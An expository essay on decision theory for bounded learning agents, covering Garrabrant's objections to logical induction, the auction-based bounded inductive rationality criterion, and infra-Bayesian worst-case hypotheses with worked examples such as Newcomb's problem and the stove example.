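A second objection, which Garrabrant considers more serious, is that an action may have different effects when the agent takes it at random than when the agent takes it on purpose, particularly if someone else is predicting the agent's behavior.

Suppose the agent receives the amount it takes plus $100 times the predicted probability that it takes the $5. The agent explores each action in 1% of rounds. The predictor has the same information as the agent, so it can't predict when the agent will explore.

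| Usual choice | Predicted chance of taking $5 | Reward for taking $5 | Reward for taking $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| $10 | 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

In both rows, taking the $10 earns $5 more. An agent that usually takes the $5 learns this from its exploratory rounds and switches. The predictor adjusts, and the agent then gets $11 in most rounds instead of $104. Its estimates are accurate for a single unpredictable deviation, but not for regularly taking the $5. The agent's regret comes only from exploration if the comparator is the better action under the current prediction, but it is about $93 a round if the comparator is a policy of taking the $5.

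The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The opponent is about as powerful as the agent and tries to predict the agent's choice and make the same one. If both start by cooperating, the agent gets 3 when it defects at random, because the opponent doesn't predict the defection. The agent therefore learns to defect, the opponent learns to predict this and defects too, and both end up with 1.

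Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns facts that the agent already knows. Suppose a random bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent sees the bit before it chooses, but a much more powerful predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent gets an extra $100 provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. Taking the $5 on a 0 and the $10 on a 1 earns an average of

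0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (10 + 100) = $57.50.

But once the agent sees a 0, it can no longer get the $100, so taking the $10 looks better. When it sees a 1, its choice doesn't affect what it would have done on a 0. It therefore learns to take the $10 every time and earns $10.

Before seeing the bit, the agent would prefer to commit to the other policy. Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. People who sometimes have secrets may refuse to answer a question even when they have nothing to hide, so that a refusal reveals nothing. A Bayesian agent can choose its whole policy using its prior, before it takes the bit into account. A logical inductor has no such prior to return to, and Garrabrant knew of no way to combine choosing a policy this way with uncertainty about logic.

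### A criterion for choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies the idea behind logical induction directly to choices. In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define the rewards the other options would have given.

The agent considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward in every round. A hypothesis outpromises the agent in a round if its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

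1. It doesn't overestimate in the long run. Its average estimate minus its average reward must have a limit of zero or less, or at least eventually stay below any positive number.
2. It has good reason to reject hypotheses. If a hypothesis outpromises it infinitely often, the agent must test the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds. The sum of reward minus promise over these tests must go to minus infinity as the rejections continue.

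For the choice between $5 and $10, let the rewards be 0.5 and 1. Suppose an agent always takes the $5 and estimates 0.5.

| Recommendation | Promise | Reward minus promise in a test | Can the agent reject it forever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take $5 | 1 | −0.5 | Yes, if it keeps testing it |
| Take $10 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Take $10 | 0 | 1 | It never outpromises the agent |

In every test, the agent gets the reward that the hypothesis in the second row promises, so it can reject that hypothesis only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate must be 1. To avoid overestimating, the agent must then earn 1 on average, which requires taking the $10 in almost all rounds. The pessimistic hypothesis in the third row has no influence, whereas a wealthy trader with the same belief could control a logical inductor's estimate.

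### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its current wealth, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one that has lost all its wealth can eventually bid again.

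In one of the paper's examples, hypothesis number i gets an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, which is about 16 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.0016 a round. The allowance also limits how soon a good hypothesis can win. Suppose "take $10 and get 1" is tenth on the list, and the nine hypotheses before it all recommend the $5 and predict a reward of 0.5. The tenth can't win until it has more than 0.5 to bid, which takes about 3 × 10^21 rounds.

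A larger allowance shortens the wait. With an allowance of 1/(√n × i²), the tenth hypothesis wins after about 660 rounds, but the bound on average overestimation after 10,000 rounds rises to 0.033. Both allowances satisfy the criterion, since it only concerns the limit as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. If they had the same amount, some hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice in advance, predict a reward of 1 for a different option every time, and never be tested.

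### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose an efficient method can identify, in every round, an option that pays at least some known amount. Then, in the limit, the agent's average reward is at least the average of those amounts. The proof is the same as for the $10, because a hypothesis that predicts only the guaranteed amount never overestimates the reward.

This theorem covers cases in which the environment predicts the agent. In one example, the first option pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in that round, and 0 otherwise. Even a perfectly informed agent could not choose the better option, because whichever option it chose, the other would have paid more. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the first option in almost all rounds and earns 0.5 each time it does.

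A similar theorem applies to payoffs that look random to the agent. Suppose one option pays a remote binary digit of π, and the other pays a known amount that alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to bet on the digit when the known amount is 0.3 and to take the known amount when it is 0.6, earning 0.55 on average.

When two such agents play a game, each is guaranteed at least its maximin payoff in the limit, which is the most it can secure with a fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that payoff is 1. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of agents converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. Two agents can therefore cooperate almost all the time. In the proof, whenever one agent tests defection, the other defects too. The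 agent testing defection gets only 1 each time, so it can reject a hypothesis that promises 3 for defecting. The result depends on this coordination, and other agents that satisfy the criterion may earn little more than 1.

### Reward without low regret

None of these theorems bounds regret. In the example with the self-contradicting choice, the agent gets 0.5 from the first option when the second would have given it 1, so its regret is 0.5 per round by the usual definition. As with Hedge, the agent can avoid this only by randomizing. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomize unpredictably in practice, but they object to a theory of rationality that depends on this ability.

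They also show that reducing regret can reduce reward. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses the first of two options. The first pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more than the first. The agent's expected reward is

1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p) × p/4,

and its regret relative to the second option is p²/4. Always choosing the second option gives no regret and a reward of 0.25. Always choosing the first gives a regret of 0.25 and a reward of 0.75. An agent that meets their criterion without randomizing learns to choose the first option.

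However, the theory doesn't answer Garrabrant's second objection in every case. In his example with the $100 bonus, suppose the hypotheses can calculate the prediction before the agent acts. A hypothesis can then recommend the $10 and promise exactly what it will pay, suitably scaled. The payoff matches the promise in every test, so the agent must learn to take the $10 and loses almost all of the bonus. The guarantee compares the agent's reward with what the $10 would pay under the actual predictions, and those predictions are low because the agent takes the $10.

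The criterion also considers only the reward in the current round, so a harmful action with a high immediate reward can look better than a harmless one. Traps are another problem, because the agent must test hypotheses that keep promising more reward than it estimates it will get. If one of them promises a reward of 1 for pressing a fatal button, and the agent's estimates stay below 1, the agent must eventually press it. In the auction, this would happen once the hypothesis had enough wealth to win.

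### What a decision theory for logical inductors could deliver

Demski and Kosoy disagree about how much to expect from logical induction as a basis for decisions. Demski proposes choosing a bounded quantity as the agent's utility and taking the action with the highest conditional expectation. Kosoy questions the starting point, asking why it should matter that a trader could exploit an agent's beliefs if nobody in the agent's environment can make those trades. She thinks requirements on beliefs should follow from what helps an agent achieve its goals.

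Demski concedes that this is a weakness. He defends the criterion on the grounds that it implies many properties that are attractive for other reasons, and he would welcome a formal link to practical success. He also thinks that logical induction can represent goals that other theories struggle with. Suppose an agent wants to press a button at some point, no matter when. It could put this off every day and never do it. Demski argues that his agent would eventually press the button, because the market would learn that pressing it today makes success certain, while waiting always leaves some chance that the agent never will.

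Kosoy asked for a rigorous theorem. A proof would need to justify, among other things, the market's estimate of what happens if the agent presses the button today. If the agent keeps delaying, the price of "presses it today" may go to zero, making the estimate a ratio of two tiny prices, as in the choice between $5 and $10.

Kosoy says she would be convinced by a theory that kept all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism and allowed a wider range of goals. Demski agrees that logical induction is not such a theory, but he suspects that a broader theory contains both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism. He suggests a market with separate buying and selling prices, so the gap between them can represent uncertainty that a single probability does not express. Kosoy prefers to extend her framework by letting the agent treat the results of computations as observations.

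## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses and worst-case choice

A Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe, so it is false if it gets any part of the world wrong. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian hypotheses can describe some regularities and leave the rest open, so they only have to include the truth among the possibilities they allow. Such a hypothesis allows a range of expected rewards for each action, and the agent compares actions by the lowest expected reward in that range.

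### Leaving part of the world open

In one example sequence, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule. An imprecise hypothesis for this sequence is the set of all probability distributions under which the repetition is certain. This set contains the true distribution however complex the odd-numbered bits are.

Kosoy explained on AXRP that a Bayesian agent can't get the same effect by averaging over the set, because any average it can compute gives definite probabilities for the odd bits, and the real process may be too complex for any computable forecast to match. In her view, a Bayesian agent is falsely certain that the whole world is simple enough for it to compute. This may do little harm when the agent only makes predictions, since normalized Solomonoff induction still learns the even bits. It matters more when the agent's actions affect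 what it sees.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents drive to either the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. Each hypothesis gives the expected number of leisure trips and the expected number of trips on the third road. It does not specify how the leisure trips divide between beach and cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights.

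Suppose there are 800 leisure trips and 500 trips on the third road. If every red and green light lasts one minute, drivers wait 450 minutes in total, however residents split between the beach and the cinema. The city could instead give beach traffic 90 seconds of green and 30 of red, and cinema traffic the reverse. Drivers would wait about 363 minutes in total if every resident chose the beach, but 763 if every resident chose the cinema. Under the worst-case rule, the city chooses the equal lights because their longest possible total wait is 450 minutes rather than 763.

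### Credal sets and worst-case value

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, which means that it contains its boundary and every weighted average of its members. With two outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities.

Kosoy illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from an urn has a chosen colour. People usually value red and black equally, but they value either bet less on the unknown urn. A single probability can't explain this, because the expected payoffs of the red and black bets on an urn must add up to $100. If the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on that urn has a worst-case value of $40. Holding half of each bet pays $50 for certain, so hedging can raise the worst-case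 value.

Requiring the set to be closed and convex doesn't affect any decision. A weighted average of distributions never has a lower expected reward than the worst of them, so adding these averages to the set doesn't change the worst case.

An imprecise hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(a) to each action a. In each round, the agent takes an action a, nature picks a distribution P from h(a), and an outcome y is drawn from P. The agent sees y and receives the reward r(a, y). Nature's choice may depend on the whole history and on the current action. Kosoy treats nature as a metaphor for features of the world that are hard or impossible to model, not as an actual opponent.

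The worst-case values of an action and of the whole hypothesis are

v_h(a) = min over P in h(a) of the expected value of r(a, y) under P,

V_h = max over a of v_h(a).

If h contains the truth, regret over T rounds is

T × V_h − the agent's expected total reward.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026) use these definitions in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. The comparator is chosen with knowledge of h but not of nature's choices. Regret can be negative because nature's choices may be better for the agent than the worst case. If every credal set has one member, the definitions reduce to those for an ordinary bandit. When actions have lasting effects, a hypothesis instead assigns each policy a credal set of distributions over whole histories.

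Learnability has the same definition as for ordinary hypotheses, except that average regret must go to zero whatever nature does within each hypothesis. In a discounted run, let R_h(π) be V_h minus the lowest average reward that h allows under policy π, with both averages weighted by the discount factor γ. The requirement is then

R_h(π_γ) → 0 as γ → 1, for every h in the class.

Infra-Bayesianism assumes that some hypothesis, which is a set of probability distributions, contains the true distribution, rather than that some hypothesis is exactly true. A hypothesis that allows every distribution always satisfies this assumption, but its worst-case value is the lowest possible reward. A useful hypothesis therefore has to exclude some distributions, and its user has to argue that the true distribution is not among them.

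Kosoy and Pathak contrast this approach with agnostic guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and compare the learner with the best policy in a class. For bandits, such guarantees can be impossible when the class is infinite. Imprecise hypotheses restrict what nature can do, so they can allow infinitely many actions. Kosoy acknowledges that the comparator is weaker in return, because the agent is compared with a worst-case value instead of the reward that the best fixed action would have received given what nature actually did.

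### The prior and the uncertainty inside a hypothesis

An infra-Bayesian agent can have a prior over its hypotheses, just as a Bayesian agent can, but the distributions inside each hypothesis have no weights. The value of a policy π is

Σ w(h) × min over P in h(π) of the expected reward under P, summed over all hypotheses.

Suppose an agent in a bandit problem has three actions, usually called "arms": a good arm, a poor arm and taking shelter. The agent gives weight 0.95 to a hypothesis that predicts normal conditions and 0.05 to one that allows a meteor to strike at any time.

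| Action | Normal conditions | Worst case with a meteor | Value with the prior | Value with one merged credal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good arm | 0.9 | 0 | 0.855 | 0 |
| Poor arm | 0.5 | 0 | 0.475 | 0 |
| Shelter | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.1 |

With the prior, the agent plays the good arm. It would take shelter only if the meteor hypothesis had a weight above 0.875. If one credal set contained both possibilities, the agent would always take shelter. So the worst-case rule doesn't make the agent prepare for every conceivable disaster if its prior gives enough weight to hypotheses that exclude such disasters. A hypothesis under which every action has the same worst-case value has no effect on the choice.

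The designer also has to decide which unknowns the agent should try to learn. If the chance of rain is unknown but never changes, the class should have a separate hypothesis for each possible chance. In the weather game, the agent can then earn about 0.9 a day in the long run if the true chance is 0.9. A single hypothesis that let nature pick any chance from 0.1 to 0.9 each day would make past weather useless for prediction. Either call would then have a worst-case value of 0.1, while tossing a coin that nature couldn't predict would have a worst-case value of 0.5.

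A policy's average regret over the prior limits its regret under each hypothesis. The regret R_h(π) is never negative, so it is at most the prior-weighted average divided by the hypothesis's prior weight w(h). For example, if the average is 0.001 a round and the weight is 0.05, the limit is 0.02 a round. A policy with the highest value under the prior also has the lowest average regret, so such policies learn any finite learnable class in which every hypothesis has positive weight.

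### An example with two arms

Suppose arms A and B pay rewards between 0 and 1, and the agent considers two hypotheses about their expected rewards in every round.

| Hypothesis | A pays at least | B pays at least | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ambitious | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If A's expected reward is always at least 0.6 and B's is always at least 0.9, both hypotheses contain the truth. An agent that considered only the modest one could take A forever, earn about 0.6 a round and have no regret. If the agent has low regret under both, it must earn about 0.9, because

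average reward ≥ V_h − average regret under h

for every hypothesis h that contains the truth. The highest worst-case value among those hypotheses therefore determines what the agent secures.

A simple rule achieves this over 10,000 rounds. The agent takes B until its total reward after n rounds falls below 0.9n − 3.04√n, then takes A for the rest of the run. If the ambitious hypothesis contains the truth, a version of Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of ever switching to one in 10,000, so the expected regret is at most 0.9.

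If only the modest hypothesis contains the truth, B's reward might be exactly 0.4. The agent then switches after 37 rounds and has lost 7.4 compared with taking A. Nature could also keep B's reward high for thousands of rounds before lowering it, but by then the agent has earned far more than 0.6 a round. Before the last round with B, the total reward over n rounds is at least 0.9n − 3.04√n, which is never more than 7.7 below 0.6n. The last round can add 0.6 to the loss, so the regret is at most 8.3.

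The agent doesn't always find out which hypotheses contain the truth. If nature can give B a reward of 0.4 but never does, the agent keeps taking B and loses nothing by its mistake. Kosoy and Pathak note that their learner likewise doesn't need to learn about possibilities that nature never uses.

This example is easy because there are only two hypotheses and taking B tests the ambitious one directly. Kosoy warns that regret bounds are often poor when each hypothesis is just an inequality on expected reward. Her main theorem covers hypotheses that are linear equations on expected outcomes, such as a constant total of leisure trips, and bounds regret by about √T, ignoring other factors. Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for a special case. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) adapts the decision-estimation coefficient to imprecise hypotheses.

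### Why separate conditioning makes plans inconsistent

A natural way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it. But this can lead the agent to abandon a plan that was best when the agent made it, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

Suppose the agent sees a light that is either red or green. When the light is green, the agent receives a reward without having to choose, and when it is red, the agent must go left or right. Its hypothesis contains two environments and all mixtures of them, so the worst case for any plan is one of those two environments.

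| Environment | Chance of red | Reward on green | Reward for left on red | Reward for right on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent red | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rare red | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.1 |

Before seeing the light, the agent evaluates both plans. Going left on red earns 0.5 in the frequent-red environment and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 in the rare-red one, so its worst-case value is 0.4. Going right on red earns 1 in the frequent-red environment and 0.22 in the rare-red one, so its worst-case value is 0.22. The agent plans to go left because that plan has the higher worst-case value.

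If the light turns red and the agent conditions each environment separately, going left has a worst-case value of 0 and going right has a worst-case value of 0.1, so the agent goes right. Evaluated from the start, an agent that always updates this way has a worst-case value of only 0.22.

The original plan balanced the outcomes for red and green. Once the light is red, going left does worst in the frequent-red environment, but that environment gives good outcomes when the light is green. Conditioning each environment separately discards this information, along with the fact that red is less likely in the rare-red environment.

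### Measures with offsets

After an observation, the infra-Bayesian update represents each environment by a pair (m, b). The measure m keeps the original probabilities of everything that is still possible, without rescaling them to add up to 1. The offset b is the expected reward from the possibilities that the observation has ruled out, weighted by their original probabilities. To value an action, the agent adds b to the action's expected reward under m for each pair and takes the lowest total.

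| Environment | Total of m after red | Offset b | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent red | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Rare red | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.22 |

The worst-case values are again 0.4 for left and 0.22 for right, so the agent follows its plan. Without the offsets, the unnormalized measures would give worst-case values of 0 for left and 0.02 for right, and the agent would still depart from its plan.

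The agent can rescale the results so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. Here it subtracts 0.2 and divides by 0.2, which gives 1 for left and 0.1 for right, the same as the rewards in the rare-red environment. The frequent-red environment no longer affects the choice because the agent's offset there is 0.5 whatever it does now.

With only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every action's value, so the actions are ranked as they would be under Bayes' rule. With several distributions, the offsets depend on the reward function and on what the agent would have done after other observations, neither of which a Bayesian posterior requires. The agent can also avoid updating by choosing its whole policy at the start and following it.

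Kosoy credits Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1993) with the correct update rule, which they stated in terms of preferences over actions instead of measures and offsets. She thinks infra-Bayesianism is new mainly in combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning. Demski thought that generalizing to measure-offset pairs was necessary for guarantees in non-computable worlds. Kosoy doubts this and thinks that good learning algorithms matter more in practice.

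### Environments that predict the agent's policy

The same framework can represent an environment that predicts what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. An open box always contains $1,000. The agent can take only the closed box or both boxes.

The hypothesis lets nature choose the prediction. It also assigns an infinite reward if the agent acts contrary to the prediction, so a false prediction is never the worst case. The agent never sees this reward, because the predictor is accurate.

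| Choice | Reward if the predictor expects one box | Reward if the predictor expects both | Worst case without the rule | Worst case with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With the rule, the agent takes only the closed box. On AXRP, Kosoy described a later version that replaces the infinite reward with an empty credal set. No distribution is then compatible with a false prediction, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention. Gelb studies repeated versions of such problems in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

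Offsets help when the prediction concerns a choice in another situation. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100, and on tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. After heads, the prediction that the agent pays has an offset of $500,000. Paying therefore has a value of $500,000 − $50 = $499,950, while refusing has a value of zero, so the agent pays.

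The method fails if the agent might never get to test a false prediction. Suppose the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. Nature can leave the box empty by wrongly predicting that the agent would take both. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can't prove the prediction wrong, and no policy has a worst-case reward above $1,000. The framework therefore requires pseudocausality, which means that what the agent would do in a situation with probability zero must not affect what happens.

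### Why the worst case?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked Kosoy why the agent must use the worst case within a hypothesis. He suspected that using the best case would give the same results with suitable changes elsewhere. Risk aversion seemed like a weak justification to him, because cautious people don't usually reason from the literal worst case.

Kosoy replied that only the worst case gives the guarantee she wants. If one hypothesis in a learnable class contains the truth, the agent's average reward in the limit is at least that hypothesis's worst-case value, and no similar guarantee holds for the best case. Many classes with traps are not learnable, so the guarantee does not cover them.

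Her reply is correct about guarantees. Suppose a hypothesis allows expected rewards from 0.6 to 0.7 for A and from 0.4 to 0.95 for B. An agent that chooses by the best case takes B and may earn only 0.4 on average forever, even though its hypothesis contains the truth. An agent that chooses by the worst case takes A and earns at least 0.6 on average. The worst-case agent has this guarantee because the minimum over a credal set that contains the truth is a lower limit on the true expected reward, while the maximum is only an upper limit.

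Optimism can still help the agent choose between hypotheses. The algorithm in Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* picks the plausible hypothesis with the highest worst-case value and takes the best action under that hypothesis, much as the two-arm agent tries B first. If that value is too high, disappointing results eventually rule the hypothesis out. Such results don't correct optimism about nature's choices within a hypothesis, because the hypothesis already allows them.

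Shah was right, however, that problems with predictors don't require the worst-case rule. Kosoy agreed that an agent that assumed the best case and treated a false prediction as infinitely bad would behave the same way in Newcomb's problem. The argument for the worst-case rule therefore depends on wanting a guaranteed minimum. Someone who cares more about typical results could reasonably prefer another rule.

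One alternative is minimax regret, which chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret. Kosoy says this reduces to the worst-case rule if hypotheses may depend on the reward function. The reduction gives each environment an offset equal to 1 minus the best reward available in that environment.

| Environment | A pays | B pays | Offset | A plus offset | B plus offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
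| Low | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| High | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

A has the better worst case without offsets, 0.6 against 0.5, but B has the better worst case with them, 0.9 against 0.6. B also minimizes the largest regret. B's value of 0.9 guarantees a reward of at least 0.5 in the low environment and 0.9 in the high one. Offsets thus let the guaranteed minimum vary with the true environment.

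Kosoy went further, claiming that virtually any guarantee one might want can take this form. Her claim concerns a series of increasingly demanding requirements, each of which sets a minimum reward for every environment. Under mild assumptions, she said, there is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis for which the best policy meets the most demanding requirement possible. She described this as an unpublished theorem. Gelb's 2025 sequence cites Kosoy's informal notes rather than a published proof for the claim that other decision rules reduce to the worst-case rule. The calculation above confirms the reduction for minimax regret but doesn't establish the general theorem. Even if the theorem holds, a designer would still have to decide which requirements to choose.

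## How much the infra-Bayesian guarantee secures

If an imprecise hypothesis contains the true environment, an agent with low regret under that hypothesis earns at least about the hypothesis's worst-case value. The guarantee covers only the total reward. If the environment allows more reward than the worst-case value, the agent can lose the surplus through avoidable mistakes and still meet the guarantee. How much the guarantee protects the agent therefore depends on how close the worst-case value is to what the agent could earn.

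### Wasting good fortune

Suppose an agent has burned its hand every time it touched a stove. Each touch reduces its reward by 1, and the rest of the day brings a reward between 0 and 10. The agent's hypothesis specifies the penalty for touching but allows any reward in that range for the rest of the day. Touching the stove is a dominated action, which means that another action gives more reward whatever else happens. The worst-case value is 0, because the rest of every day may bring 0, and the best the agent can do then is leave the stove alone.

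Suppose an agent touches the stove whenever its total reward so far is at least 1. Its total can never fall below 0, so its regret under the hypothesis is never above 0. If the rest of each day brings a reward of 6, the agent touches the stove every day after the first. Over 10,000 days, it loses 9,999 by touching the stove and ends with 50,001, far above the guaranteed 0.

The stove example comes from Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. An agent avoids a stove on a rainy day, when things are going as badly as it expects. The rain stops, and the agent suspects a trick to lure it to the stove. Then it finds a coin. The sunshine and the coin together outweigh the harm of a burn, so a trick can't explain them, and neither can any of the agent's hypotheses. The regret bound no longer gives the agent a reason to avoid the stove. Matolcsi calls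 the story somewhat unfair because it needs a lot of luck that no hypothesis in the class explains.

For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't rule out the policy that takes a loss-incurring action for as long as the observations alternate. Suppose each observed 1 adds 10 to the agent's loss and each use of the action adds 1. The agent would lose an average of 6 a round if nature kept up the pattern, but nature could make it lose 10 a round by sending only 1s.

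### Exploration or error

In the discussion below Matolcsi's post, Kosoy objected that the agent touches the stove to explore, testing hypotheses under which touching is sometimes good, and that it couldn't learn without such tests. She wrote that people who played with chemicals may once have looked just as foolish, but their work led to fertilizers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already learned that the stove is hot. It seemed odd to him that a change in the weather could remove the guarantee that the agent will avoid it.

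Kosoy agreed that the regret bound doesn't rule this out, but she doubted that a natural algorithm would do it. Nothing in an optimistic algorithm makes it touch the stove unless a plausible hypothesis favours touching. She added the condition that the best policy under the chosen hypothesis be a reasonable one. That condition matters because, in the example above, never touching the stove and touching it whenever the total allows have the same worst-case value, so both count as best. Kosoy's reply therefore depends on the details of the algorithm as well as on its regret bound.

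She then looked for a stronger requirement, and called a policy robustly optimal if it is the limit of policies that are best when the hypothesis includes a little random noise. In the stove example, noise would bring some good days that nature couldn't prevent. Touching the stove on those days would lower even the worst-case total, so only the policy of never touching it is robustly optimal.

Kosoy first proposed that the agent should converge to a robustly optimal policy for the true hypothesis, but she soon withdrew this because several imprecise hypotheses can contain the truth at once, and there may be no policy that is optimal for all of them. She also considered requiring a robustly optimal policy for some narrower version of a true hypothesis. However, one narrower version of complete ignorance is that the costly action brings good observations, and an agent that believes this should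 take the costly action. A hypothesis that actions never affect observations would avoid this problem, but she wasn't sure the requirement was consistent in that case. She guessed that it would be if the agent could randomize in a way nature can't see, though this might prevent the framework from handling Newcomb's problem.

She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never be sure that touching has no benefit elsewhere. This justifies only a small loss. An agent that explores with probability 1/n on day n touches the stove about 10 times in 10,000 days, while the regret bound permits 9,999 touches.

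Another option is to change the comparator. In an online comment, Vinayak Pathak suggested a definition of regret that becomes ordinary regret when the credal set contains every distribution, and Bayesian regret when it contains only one. Every burn adds to ordinary regret, because the best policy for the actual environment never touches the stove. But ordinary regret is a much harder standard to meet. In the weather game, if nature can choose any weather, no agent can guarantee a regret below 0.5 a day against an informed comparator. An agent can match the weaker infra-Bayesian comparator, but regret measured against it doesn't include the burns.

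### The square-free sequence

More informative hypotheses reduce the surplus an agent can waste. Matolcsi shows this with a sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square larger than 1) and a 0 everywhere else. It begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, and in the long run 6/π² of the bits, or about 0.608, are 1s. The agent takes a loss of 10 for each 1. Action X adds no loss and action Y adds a loss of 1, and neither affects the sequence.

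Suppose first that a classical agent considers only finite-state hypotheses, which describe the environment as a machine with a finite number of internal states. Without randomness, such a machine's output eventually repeats, but the square-free sequence never does. If the sequence eventually repeated every m positions, we could start from a square-free position in the repeating part and keep adding m, and every position we reached would have a 1. But for any prime p that doesn't divide m, one of the first p² positions reached this way is divisible by p², so its bit is 0. A machine with randomness could match the sequence for long only by luck.

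An agent can therefore have low regret under every finite-state hypothesis and still play Y as long as it sees the square-free sequence. If the real environment produces that sequence, the agent loses 1 in every round.

Now add an imprecise hypothesis that every position divisible by 4 or 9 has a 0, while nature chooses the other bits. The fixed positions make up

1/4 + 1/9 − 1/36 = 1/3

of the total, so two thirds remain open. If the agent always plays X, the worst nature can do is put a 1 at every open position, which costs 6.67 a round. Nature can also produce the square-free sequence, because the hypothesis allows it. An agent that responded by always playing Y would lose 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 a round, and so have a regret of 0.41 a round under this hypothesis. No agent with low regret can behave that way.

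Matolcsi doesn't take the calculation further, but it also shows that the guarantee still allows an agent to play Y in half the rounds. The agent would lose only 6.58 a round, which is below the limit. The share of rounds in which it can play Y falls as the hypothesis covers more squares.

| Positions fixed at 0 | Pattern repeats every | Share left open | Worst-case cost with X | Rounds in which the agent may play Y |
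|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 10 | All |
| Multiples of 4 | 4 | 0.750 | 7.50 | All |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 36 | 0.667 | 6.67 | 59% |
| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 900 | 0.640 | 6.40 | 32% |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 44,100 | 0.627 | 6.27 | 19% |

If the class contains every hypothesis of this kind, the share of rounds in which an agent that learns the class plays Y must go to zero. The agent does not need a hypothesis that describes the whole sequence. A classical class of finite-state hypotheses does not provide this guarantee.

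### Choosing a hypothesis class

The same reasoning gives a general check for environments in which actions don't affect observations. Let g be the average reward the agent would earn in the real environment if it made no mistakes. For any hypothesis h that contains the truth,

average loss from mistakes ≤ g − V_h + average regret under h.

Learning reduces the last term, but the gap g − V_h remains however long the run is. A designer should compare this gap with the loss from the mistakes that matter. In the stove example, the gap is 6 and the loss from a burn is 1, so the bound gives no protection against burns.

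The gap depends on the rewards as well as on the pattern. If the agent lost 100 instead of 10 for each 1, a hypothesis covering the multiples of 4, 9, 25 and 49 would leave a gap of 1.9, and the agent could play Y in every round. To rule that out, a hypothesis of this kind must cover the multiples of the squares of the first seven primes, and its pattern repeats only after about 261 billion positions. So when the agent doesn't understand large rewards, the guarantee can allow small mistakes, even ones that the agent understands well. If the designer knows that the agent can't influence those rewards, the designer can leave them out of the reward function. In the stove example, the gap is zero if the reward function includes only burns.

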